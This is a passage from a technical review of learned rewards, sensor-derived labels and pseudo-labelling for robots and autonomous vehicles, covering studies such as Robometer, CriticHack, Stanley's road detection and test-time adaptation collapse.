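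In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on both progress scores and comparisons between recordings. Their collection of over a million recordings includes many failed attempts without progress scores, but these can still be ranked below successful ones. They also create comparisons by playing part of a successful video backwards or pairing a video with the wrong instruction. On unfamiliar robots and scenes, agreement between the model's ranking of attempts and the true order was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the model was trained on progress scores alone. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

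In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply comparisons to road risk. They point out that risk, unlike distance, has no objective true value. Their software compares pairs of places near the car, and ranks a place that the car and another vehicle would reach at the same moment as riskier than one where their paths cross at different times. A driving model that learned to reproduce these rankings did better on success and collision measures in simulation. Written rules determined the rankings, so the model learned the rules' ordering of risks without people judging individual scenes.

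#### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can judge a task it was never specifically trained on, given a video and a written instruction. Lee and colleagues tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, whose progress labels people had checked. The models graded each recording from 1 to 5. RoboReward 8B, which the team trained for this purpose, was off by 0.67 levels on average. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. These were 2025 models, so the ranking is out of date. Accuracy also varied widely between settings, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 levels on recordings of one two-armed robot.

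The team then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The results with the person's scores and with RoboReward's differ by five attempts on one task and two on the other, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference between the two models is larger. The robot trained on the less accurate scores barely learned to move the toy, even though the models' mean errors, 0.91 and 0.67, may look similar.

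Learned rewards also produced large gains in other tests on real robots. Liang and colleagues raised success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, and people only had to put the objects back. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success across four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and reached up to 100% when people helped during training.

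### Rewarded for the wrong drawer

Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that the reward model scores highly by mistake. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a smaller version of RoboReward raised success only to 55%. It often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's scores. The scores rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

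A developer who checks real success would notice that failure, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found another kind of failure that this check misses. They instructed a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it on scores from Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they instead based the reward on the simulator's exact record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

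The behaviour carried over to a real robot. After training in simulation on Robometer's scores, the robot succeeded in 17.5% of attempts, up from 10.8%, but opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%, up from 8.3%. The success rate alone would not have shown the increase in wrong-drawer errors.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, in which a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. Against wrong-drawer failures, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

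#### Why both outcomes grew

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises large departures from the starting policy. The best policy for such training gives each outcome a probability proportional to its old probability × e^(reward/β), where a smaller β allows larger changes. Under the starting policy, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

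As a simplified example, suppose every attempt receives the average score of its group and β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to about 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to about 47%. The robot opens the wrong drawer more often, even though the judge scores that mistake slightly below success, because an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace.

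A developer can therefore check a proposed reward before training. The developer runs the starting policy once, has a person or the simulator sort the results, and scores them with the reward. If a harmful kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training.

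Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, redraws the images and scores those instead, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%. A car can't redraw a real street like this, but a developer could still apply the check to recorded drives.

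The check catches only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to look for. In driving, the risk is probably dangerous manoeuvres that resemble good ones. A car that overtakes through too small a gap and arrives early looks more successful than a car that waits. A learned evaluator like Waymo's Critic could encourage such overtaking if it scored those trips above hesitant ones.

### Adding rewards to recorded drives

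Fleets hold large amounts of recorded driving without rewards. A developer can add rewards to these recordings and use offline reinforcement learning to train a new policy on them without letting it act. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* for pedestrian crossings where a parked or queuing vehicle blocks the view.

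This reward function depends on the risk to pedestrians. Software checks for a pedestrian on the road, a partly hidden crossing, or a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. If the combined risk is high enough, the car receives a penalty proportional to v²/d, where v is its speed and d is its distance from the pedestrian. At 20 metres, slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second reduces v²/d from 5 to 1.25. If the combined risk is lower, the car receives a reward for speed. A separate penalty for abrupt changes of speed always applies.

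The switch is effectively a yes-or-no label, and an error in it reverses the reward's effect. If the software misses a pedestrian, the reward encourages the car to go faster. Asodia and colleagues compared the automatic switch with one person's judgement on 1,315 real images. The person marked 318 as unsafe and the software flagged a similar number, so the two sets of rewards had similar distributions. But the software flagged only 28.9% of the 318 images the person had marked. Random flags would have matched about 25%, because the software flagged about a quarter of all the images.

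The software made some basic errors, such as missing a clearly visible pedestrian, possibly because the pixels below the person's feet showed road markings as well as plain road. It also detected a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the annotator had overlooked. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it used little data and a single annotator. It still shows that software and an annotator can produce similar overall distributions of rewards while disagreeing about most of the dangerous moments.

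The generated rewards worked much better in simulation, where the software had been trained on matching images. The team compared them with two alternatives: setting the reward to zero for half of the recordings, and using scores from a small vision-language model. With the learning method BPPO, in the heaviest pedestrian traffic and with the view fully blocked, the car hit a pedestrian in 9% of runs with the generated rewards, 11% with the half-zero rewards and 40% with the vision-language model's scores. The model's scores did not give worse results with every learning method, but the model took about 60 hours to score the recordings, compared with half an hour for the rules.

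#### Yes-or-no safety labels

Haroon and Fleming investigated how much safety information a developer needs to choose good recordings to imitate. They used fifteen simulated tasks, such as reaching a goal without exceeding a budget for safety costs. Their software trains on pairs of short clips to predict which is safer, then ranks whole recordings. For 200 recordings, it also receives a yes-or-no label for whether the run exceeded its budget. A statistical test on these labels determines how much of the ranking to keep, and a policy then copies the selected runs.

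The resulting policies stayed within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks. Three established methods that receive a numeric cost for every step did so on five, four and two. Haroon and Fleming also trained a filter on the 200 yes-or-no labels alone, which record only whether a run exceeded its limit, and it stayed within budget on eleven tasks. Replacing those labels with numeric costs, which also show by how much a run exceeded its limit, brought no improvement.

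Haroon and Fleming's result is consistent with the finding by Lee and colleagues that graded scores work better than a learned yes-or-no detector. The robot in Lee and colleagues' study had to improve by trial and error, so it needed credit for partial progress. Haroon and Fleming used labels only to choose which existing runs to copy. Their labels also came from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how well 200 hurried human judgements would work.

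The method could guarantee, with 90% confidence, that at most a quarter of the selected runs were unsafe on only four of the fifteen tasks, and a quarter would be far too many for a road vehicle. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the policy trained on those runs. On one task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59, against a limit of 20.

### When the penalty comes after the harm

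The main objection to using rewards in safety-critical systems is that the penalty for a dangerous act comes only after the act. Plaut and colleagues describe this problem, in which a system learns that an action is fatal by taking it. One crash may not be enough, since training often needs many examples to link a penalty to the decision that caused it. Kendall and colleagues could let their car fail repeatedly because it moved at walking to jogging pace on a private road with a driver ready to stop it.

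Simulation is the most direct answer. A simulated crash harms nobody, and the simulator records exactly what happened, so the reward doesn't depend on a fallible judge. But policies often perform worse on real vehicles, which Asodia and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the real world, imperfect simulated sensors and differences in how simulated and real vehicles respond. Unwanted behaviour can also transfer, as the wrong-drawer experiment showed. A simulator also penalises only the hazards somebody has built into it.

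Cost limits prevent a finished policy from accepting more crashes in exchange for speed, but they don't by themselves make the learning safe, because the software raises the penalty only after it has measured or predicted too much cost. Very low limits are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in a million trips, a developer would need about three million trips without a crash. Counting more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking or passing close to pedestrians, provides more evidence sooner, but it has the same weakness as reward shaping, since a car can improve on the warning signs without becoming safer.

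Learning from recorded data requires no new experiments, but the data contain no evidence about actions that nobody took. If every recorded car steered round a grey object, the log contains no reward for driving over it. The learner has to estimate the value of that action, and if the estimate is too high, the error will lead the new policy to choose it. Some methods therefore lower the estimates for actions that the data don't contain.

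The crossing experiment shows that such caution can keep a vehicle from reaching its destination in time. In heavy pedestrian traffic with the view fully blocked, a method of this type had no collisions in 100 runs, but it reached its destination in only 42 and ran out of time in the other 58. Another offline method, which avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions, reached its destination in 91 runs but had three collisions, so neither method would be acceptable in a city.

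A takeover penalty avoids this objection because the driver acts before the harm occurs, but it requires a driver who is attentive and has enough time to react. The safest way to use rewards for a road vehicle is therefore to train on recordings and in simulation, with a separate limit on crashes, and to take from the road only the penalties that come before serious harm, such as those for takeovers and hard braking. A hazard will still carry no penalty if it is missing from the recordings and the simulator and the driver doesn't notice it.

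## Labels taken from the system's own sensors

A vehicle's sensors can detect a hazard that the driver never noticed, such as a wheel slipping on ice. In self-supervision, that reading becomes the label for a different input, such as a camera image of the same stretch of road taken two seconds earlier. Because the wheel sensor measures slip rather than the road's appearance, its label can differ from the camera model's prediction, unlike a pseudo-label, which is taken from that prediction.

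### One sensor labels for another

In 2005, Stanford University's robot car Stanley won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Its laser range finders could identify safe ground only close to the car, which limited how fast it could drive. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, describe how a camera extended the range:

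1. The lasers, together with the car's estimate of its own position, identify a patch of drivable ground just ahead.
2. The software finds that patch in the camera image and builds a model of its appearance.
3. It compares the rest of the image with this model and marks similar ground farther away as drivable.
4. The result goes into the map that the car uses to plan its path.

The race logs showed that Stanley could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera. But the lasers had checked only the nearby patch, so the label for the distant road depended on the assumption that ground that looks similar is equally drivable. That assumption fails for a ditch the same colour as the track, which the lasers would detect only once the car was close, perhaps too late at racing speed.

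### A later event labels an earlier view

A collision can label the images that preceded it. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors*, used this method to teach a radio-controlled car to drive through the corridors of a university building:

1. Four times a second, the car records a camera image, its steering command and the reading from a collision sensor.
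2. When the sensor registers a hit, the software labels that moment "collision".
3. The software goes back over the preceding twelve steps, or three seconds, and links the hit to each image and to the steering commands that followed it.
4. A model learns to predict, from an image and a planned series of steering commands, whether the car will hit something at each of the next twelve steps.

Each training example includes the steering commands because the image alone does not determine the outcome. The same view of a corridor may lead to a collision if the car turns left but not if it goes straight.

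The car collected 158,400 data points in 11 hours, and nobody labelled a collision by hand. The test was a 75-metre loop with five intersections, and the car received a direction two seconds before each one. It finished without a crash in four of five trials. An earlier reinforcement-learning method crashed in all five, on average after about 5% of the route. The test used the same corridors as the training, so it did not measure how the car would do in an unfamiliar building.

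Kahn and colleagues also wanted the car to favour routes past doors, which a bumper cannot detect. A person marked the doors in 345 images, and a detector trained on those images labelled the rest. Kahn and colleagues treated the detector's output as correct, although they acknowledge that such models make mistakes. The door labels were therefore less independent than the collision labels, even though the same software stored both.

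#### Which part of a failed run was unsafe?

A car that hits a wall on its third lap may have driven safely for most of the run, so labelling every moment "unsafe" would be wrong. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) proposes a rule for labelling the car's state at each moment, defined by its speeds, rate of turn, position on the track and heading. The rule labels every state from a successful run "safe". It labels a state from a failed run "unsafe" unless successful runs contain nearby states on all sides of it, in which case it leaves the state out.

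Suppose a car in a failed run entered a bend one metre from the centre line. If successful runs entered the bend at the same speed and heading but at 0.8 and 1.2 metres, the software does not label the state unsafe. The rule works only if a state between safe states is also safe. A bollard in the middle of the track would violate this condition, because a car driving straight at it would be between the positions of cars that passed safely on its left and right. Searching only a small area around each state reduces this risk, but the method then needs more successful runs to find any neighbours.

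Cao and colleagues used the labels to train a safety model, then trained a driving model to imitate an expert controller while avoiding states that the safety model rated as dangerous. The driving model used only camera images and motion measurements as input. In a racing simulator, it completed 50 consecutive laps within 80 rounds of training, while a model trained by imitation alone never completed more than ten. The driving model was slower than the expert, averaging 5.67 seconds a lap against 4.81. Its performance also varied widely during training, and Cao and colleagues stopped training when performance was at a peak. The method needs failed runs as well as successful ones, and failures that are harmless in a simulator would wreck real racing cars.

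### Learning which ground a robot can cross

Self-supervision suits off-road robots because the right label depends on the robot. An annotator can outline a patch of tall grass but may not know whether a particular robot would get stuck in it. The robot can find out by trying to cross, though the result may not hold for other robots or on other days.

Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, take this answer from motor and motion sensors. A person first chooses some smooth, easy ground, and the robot spends five minutes on it to record a reference. A small neural network then compresses each short stretch of sensor readings into 16 numbers, arranged so that ground with similar effects on the robot gets similar numbers. The score for new ground is its cosine similarity to the reference:

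score = (a · p) / (|a| × |p|)

Here a is the average set of numbers for the smooth ground, and p is the set for the ground under the robot. With two numbers instead of 16, a = (1, 0) and p = (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 0.6, while ground that matches a exactly scores 1. The software finds the robot's path in the camera images, applies the score to similar-looking ground, and trains the camera model on these scores.

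The team tested the method on two robots, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Husky, using about 50,000 images of 11 kinds of terrain. In one area, they compared sources of labels by the effort of Spot's planned paths, which they calculated from distance and the motor current typical of each terrain. The average effort was 3.28 with labels from the learned score, 6.18 with labels based on traction, and 6.53 with labels based on vibration. Labels based on raw motor current gave the worst result, 7.98, because the current fluctuates too much over short periods.

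This comparison somewhat favours the learned score, since motor readings help produce that score and motor current also determines the effort. The comparison also measures energy use rather than danger. A robot may use little energy crossing a sheet of ice until it falls. *STATE-NAV* (2025), a study of two-legged robots, points out that nobody has validated the usual body-sensor signals as measures of fall risk.

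A label can also be right for one robot and wrong for another. In a forest, Husky drove over low branches with little effort, while Spot's legs got stuck. Husky's model therefore ranked a shortcut through the trees above the gravel path around them, and Spot's model did the reverse. When Hindel and colleagues swapped the models, they had to train each one further on its new robot's forest data to correct the ranking.

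#### Sensor labels against human labels

*FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of turning a driven path into labels. The simplest marks as crossable only the strip of ground that the wheels covered in the next two seconds, and samples negative examples from the ground outside it. The second groups parts of the image by visual similarity and labels the groups that the path overlaps. The third uses a segmentation model to outline regions such as "dirt trail" or "grass". It labels a whole region "crossable" if the path covers at least 5% of it, labels the sky "not crossable", and leaves other regions unlabelled.

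The researchers trained one model on each set of labels and a fourth on human labels. A Husky then drove the same route with each model on the same day, covering 4.47 kilometres in total.

| Source of labels | Overlap with human labels in an offline test (0 to 1) | Autonomy on the route | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel path only | 0.37 | 87.5% | 8 |
| Path extended to similar-looking groups | 0.42 | 97.7% | 3 |
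| Path extended to outlined regions | 0.75 | 99.0% | 3 |
| Human annotators | 0.82 | 96.3% | 7 |

The model trained on human labels did best in the offline test but needed more help on the route than two of the self-supervised models. The offline test measured agreement with human annotators, so it favoured a model trained on human labels. The wheel-path labels did worst on both tests, probably because they covered so little of the crossable ground and marked much of the rest as a hazard.

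In the field trial, each model had only one run, so the difference between three and seven interventions could easily be chance. If both models needed help equally often, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Some interventions also had nothing to do with the labels, because the operator took over when the planner could not manage a sharp turn. The human-labelled training set had 2,952 images, while the recordings used for the automatic labels had more than 100,000 usable frames. Self-supervision is partly meant to provide more labelled data, but this difference means the trial did not compare label quality alone.

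Bonilla and colleagues attribute part of the success to labels that the robot collected itself. However, their labels came from public recordings of an all-terrain vehicle, not from the Husky. They also warn that a robot able to crush brush will label it as crossable, and that a smaller robot using those labels may then treat brush as crossable too. The transfer worked on this route, but a single day's test doesn't show that it would work in thicker vegetation.

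### Labels made in hindsight

A car approaching a parked van first gets a few laser points from its rear, then many from its side and finally some from its front. The on-board model has to judge the van from the first few points, but an offline model can use the whole recording. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe how Waymo turned this advantage into labels:

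1. A large, slow model detects objects in every frame.
2. Tracking software links the detections that belong to the same object.
3. For a stationary object, the software merges the laser points from all frames and fits one box to them. For a moving object, it refines each box using the frames before and after.
4. The software copies the refined boxes back to the individual frames, including the early ones in which the object was hard to see.

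Three experienced annotators relabelled five recordings for comparison. Measured against the dataset's official vehicle labels, the human labels scored 86.5 on a 100-point detection scale and the automatic labels scored 85.4. Under a stricter standard for the position and size of each box, the gap widened from 1.1 to 3.6 points, with scores of 60.5 and 56.9.

Hindsight labelling is a borderline case of self-supervision. The later frames are new measurements that the on-board model did not have when it made its prediction, but they become a label only when an offline model interprets them. A bumper, by contrast, registers a rock without having to classify it. The offline model learned from human labels and may fail on the same objects as the on-board model. A view from ten metres may be enough to identify the grey object at dusk if it was too small to identify at 40 metres, but an offline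 model that has never learned to tell such rocks from bags may label every frame "bag", as pseudo-labelling would.

Two experiments help separate the benefit of using later frames from the benefit of training a model on its own guesses. Qi and colleagues moved a small detector to a new set of driving conditions, where it scored 59.4. Training it on its own labels for the new data raised the score to 60.3, and training it on the offline model's labels raised it to 64.2. Some of the larger gain came from the offline model's size rather than its use of later frames.

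*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same tracking software with and without hindsight. The live version follows objects using only past frames. A second pass then uses later positions to smooth each path and fill in periods when the object was hidden. If a car disappears behind a bus and comes out on the other side, the software reconstructs the missing stretch but discards any path that would require an impossible acceleration. It also uses another model, trained on annotated data, to remove objects whose laser points do not match their class.

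| Labels used to train the detector | Score on Waymo's data |
|---|---|
| 10% human only | 53.6 |
| 10% human, the rest from live tracking | 59.1 |
| 10% human, the rest corrected in hindsight | 62.4 |
| 25% human, the rest corrected in hindsight | 65.3 |
| 100% human | 67.4 |

The second pass added 3.3 points with the same amount of human labelling. It mattered more when the researchers retrained the tracker on its own output. The corrected output gave 73% of the improvement that human labels gave, while the uncorrected output made the tracker worse than no retraining. The differences were small, around one point on a tracking scale, but their direction supports the view that hindsight does more than make the tracker agree with itself.

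Hindsight helps little when the detector never finds an object, because Ahuja and colleagues' method can refine only existing tracks. Qi and colleagues report that their system missed people who were sitting and objects that were largely hidden. *DetZero* (2023), a later offline labeller, produced fewer pedestrian labels than human annotators did, and the pedestrians it missed included distant ones. A model trained on its labels gave fewer false alarms, which is not necessarily an improvement, because a model can also reduce false alarms by learning to treat distant people as background.

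### What a 90% detection rate leaves behind

Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 crossings, 200 of them on hazardous ground where its wheels lose grip. Its slip sensor detects 90% of the hazardous crossings and gives a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones.

| | Sensor records "hazard" | Sensor records "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous crossings | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe crossings | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
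| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The sensor is right 98.8% of the time, but only 180 of its 278 hazard labels, or 65%, are correct. Because safe crossings are so common, a 1% error rate on them produces 98 false alarms. If only 20 of the 10,000 crossings were hazardous, the sensor would label about 118 as hazards, and 18 of those labels, or 15%, would be correct.

The 20 hazards labelled "safe" are harder to find, since they make up only 0.2% of the safe labels. They do more harm if they have something in common. If they are scattered among many kinds of ground, the camera model gets about nine correct labels for each wrong one and may still learn the right answer. If all 20 are patches of wet leaves over mud, where the sensor doesn't register slip, every label for that kind of ground is wrong, and more driving would add more wrong labels.

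### Places the machine avoids

All 10,000 labels in the example come from ground that the robot chose to cross. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) notes that a robot cannot safely drive over dangerous ground, so it cannot collect negative examples that way. *CATNAV* (2026) similarly objects that learning through contact with the terrain can be dangerous in hazardous places.

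Avoidance also leaves overcautious errors uncorrected. A robot that wrongly rates a ditch as crossable will drive in and get a label, though it may be damaged, but if it wrongly rates tall grass as impassable, it will stay out and never get one. An overcautious model can therefore look perfectly accurate in the log.

Many designs work with only positive labels. The robot in *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025) judges new ground solely by its similarity to ground it has already crossed. *Watch Your STEPP* (2025) describes a related technique, positive-unlabelled learning, which combines a small set of positive examples with a large unlabelled pool that may contain both normal and abnormal ones. *SyNeT* (2026) warns that such methods model hazards only indirectly, which leaves the boundary between safe and unsafe ground sensitive to biased data and rare obstacles. The best-performing set of labels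 from the Husky trial marked only the sky as not crossable.

A sensor that works at a distance can label some of the ground that the robot has never touched. The 2025 multimodal framework uses laser measurements of the terrain's shape to mark hazards there. This works for a drop or a boulder, whose shape is the hazard. It is less help with deep mud, which can be flat, or with tall grass, which can return laser points like a solid obstacle. People can also label selected images of ground that the robot avoids, which brings back some of the annotation work but directs it to places where the sensors provide no labels.

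### When both sensors fail together

Suppose the delivery robot gets a second hazard sensor, which also misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same hazard only 1% of the time, or 2 times in 200. If the same conditions cause both to fail, they can miss the same 20 hazards. The second sensor then adds no protection, even though its agreement with the first would look just as reassuring in the log.

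Dust and heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser scanners at once, as can a power fault or a blow to a shared mounting. Some faults are less obvious because each sensor still works but the sensors are misaligned in space or time. If a camera's recorded direction is wrong by one degree, a label for ground 20 metres away lands about 35 centimetres to one side. A mismatch between the sensors' clocks also displaces labels, much like the timing errors that Justo Miro and colleagues found in 3D boxes. Such errors are systematic, so a larger dataset does not average them out.

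Wheel slip causes a similar problem for robots that use wheel rotation to track their position. The robot's estimate of its path is least reliable on slippery ground, where correct labels are most needed. A developer can look for such faults by driving the robot over known objects and checking where the labels are placed. Physical limits can also reveal some bad labels, as in the later check on braking labels. A broken bumper is harder to notice because its log looks the same as the log from a working bumper on a robot that never hits anything.

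### What can be crossed and what may be crossed

A delivery robot can easily drive through a soft, nearly level flower bed. Its wheels keep their grip and its motors need little extra power, so all its sensor readings support the label "crossable". The same is true of a child's blanket spread on a lawn. These labels correctly describe how the ground affects the robot, but they omit the damage to the flowers and the possibility that a child is under the blanket.

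Extending labels to similar ground can spread this mistake. If a robot clips the edge of a flower bed and the software outlines the bed and the lawn as one region, a 5% overlap is enough for the whole region to be labelled "crossable". A more accurate slip sensor would not help, because it cannot measure whether the robot is allowed to cross. The developer has to supply that information separately, for example with a map of forbidden areas or with human labels for flower beds and blankets. This information must also override the sensor's label, or each successful trip across the flowers will add another training example that labels them crossable.

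## Labels taken from the model's own predictions

A camera model makes a prediction for every frame, including frames of ditches and flower beds that a robot never drives over. These predictions can serve as pseudo-labels for everything the camera sees, but they add no new measurements.

Training on pseudo-labels makes many models more accurate, but it can also make a model steadily worse while its confidence rises. The outcome depends mainly on where the errors occur, which classes appear in the data and how fast the model changes.

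### How a model learns from its own output

The basic procedure is self-training, in which one model labels the unlabelled data and a new model trains on those labels (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*). Developers usually keep only confident predictions, for example those with confidence above 90%. Some vary the cut-off by class and distance. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes a module that learns which predicted labels to keep. With human labels for 1% of the KITTI driving data, the method scored about 20 points higher on a 100-point detection scale than a detector trained on those labels alone. However, the labelled and unlabelled scenes came from the same collection, so the test involved little distribution shift.

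TENT, a method for test-time adaptation, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, without storing any labels. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the predicted probability of each class and the sum is over all classes. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99/1 prediction 0.06. After each batch of images, TENT takes one training step to lower the average entropy. This step changes only the scale and shift settings of the network's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network within a standard range. TENT also recalculates the averages these layers use to match the current batch.

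A third procedure uses two copies of the model. The teacher labels each batch, and the student trains on those labels, often with altered versions of the images. The teacher's parameters φ then move slightly towards the student's parameters θ:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

With α at 0.999, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way toward the student at each step. With α at 0.9, it moves 10%. Slow updates limit the harm from one bad batch, but an error that recurs in every batch still reaches the teacher. *RePL* (2026), which applies the procedure to laser scans of streets, describes this danger as confirmation bias. The student learns the teacher's mistakes, and the teacher is then updated to be more like the student.

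### When theory predicts a gain

A model can learn from its own predictions if most of them are right and the wrong ones are scattered among right ones. Suppose a detector recognises a pedestrian in nine similar images and misses them in a tenth. A new model that is trained on these labels and has to treat similar images alike will tend to label all ten "pedestrian", which corrects the miss.

Wei and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. It requires that the first model mislabels less than a third of each class. It also requires "expansion", meaning that any small group of examples becomes more than three times as large once its close neighbours of the same class join it. The new model must fit the pseudo-labels and also give the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input. The best model by that combined standard then satisfies

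new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the first model's error rate on its worst class. The term μ is the share of examples that a slight alteration could move into another class.

If the first model mislabels 10% of every class, with c = 9 and μ = 0.1%, the limit on the new error is about 2.7%. If it mislabels 30% of every class, c can be at most 3.3 and the limit is about 26%, which is hardly an improvement. The theorem is therefore most useful when the first model is already accurate.

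Expansion has to hold across all the images that could occur, so a developer cannot check it directly. It fails when errors cluster. If the camera model labels every grey, crumpled rock as a bag, those rocks have no correctly labelled rocks near them. Their nearest neighbours are real bags, so training the model to treat similar images alike reinforces the mistake. The same would happen with the patches of wet leaves that the delivery robot's slip sensor always missed.

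### A failure worked by hand

Self-labelling can fail even when the starting model is the best possible one. Suppose software gives each road scene a danger score. Safe scenes score 0 on average and hazards 2, both groups vary around their average with a variance of 1, and 10% of scenes are hazards. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes flags every scene above the cut-off

1 + ½ ln((1 − r)/r)

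where r is the share of hazards. With r at 10%, the cut-off is 2.10. The classifier then flags 46% of the hazards and 1.8% of the safe scenes, which together make up 6.2% of all scenes.

The software assigns doubtful cases to the more common class, which minimises mistakes but means that it flags fewer scenes than there are hazards. This becomes a problem if the software uses its own labels to estimate how common hazards are, because it then recalculates the cut-off from an underestimate of 6.2%.

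| Round | Assumed share of hazards | Cut-off | Real hazards detected | Scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 6.2% | 2.36 | 36% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 2.53 | 30% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.66 | 25% | 2.9% |

The road has not changed, and the software still has the correct averages for both groups. If the rounds continue, the software ends up flagging about 1.2% of scenes and detecting between 11% and 12% of hazards.

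Common measures of quality would hardly reveal the decline. Over the three rounds, overall accuracy falls only from 93.0% to 92.2%, because hazards are rare. The share of flags that are correct rises from 74% to 88%, so a developer who watched only for false alarms would see an improvement.

In this example, the software can prevent the decline by averaging the hazard probabilities instead of counting its yes-or-no decisions. A scene with a 30% chance of being a hazard then counts as 0.3 of a hazard rather than none. The average is exactly 10%, so the cut-off stays where it was. This works only while the probabilities are accurate, and distribution shift may make them inaccurate.

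*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses a related failure with a similar two-group model, in which the assumed class shares are fixed and the averages can move. Each hazard that the model labels "safe" moves the average for "safe" towards the hazards, so the model misses more of them. Eventually it predicts only one class, which is known as collapse. With the numbers above, the average score for "safe" would move from 0 to 0.2, and the "safe" group would widen until it covered every scene. The paper gives a formula relating the speed of this process to the class shares, the distance between the groups, the update rate and the proportion of "safe" labels that are really hazards.

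Entropy training can also cause collapse because a model can lower its entropy without learning anything. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two ways this happens. The network can multiply all its internal scores by a constant (a factor of five turns a 73/27 prediction into 99/1), or it can shift every prediction towards one dominant class. A constant, fully confident answer has zero entropy, which is the best possible score by TENT's measure.

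Image damage can make a model favour one class before any adaptation. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that an unadapted model sorted 19% to 24% of noisy photographs into a single class out of 1,000, where an even spread would be 0.1%. Training it only to lower the entropy of its predictions made the imbalance worse. *CAMA* (2026) proves that once a model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, lowering entropy forces that class's share of the predicted probability towards 100%.

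### Where self-labelling worked and where it collapsed

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of both outcomes. The experiments used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. On a balanced stream, in which every class appeared equally often, the unadapted model misclassified 55.8% of the images. Training a student on a teacher's labels reduced this to 38.1%, without any human labels from the stream.

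Amar and Lindenbaum then skewed the stream so that, for each kind of damage, 50 classes contributed 100 images each and the other 950 contributed one each. This meant 5% of the classes supplied 84% of the images. With fast updates, the error averaged 86.8%, and two of three runs collapsed, which they defined as the model afterwards getting more than 95% of undamaged photographs wrong.

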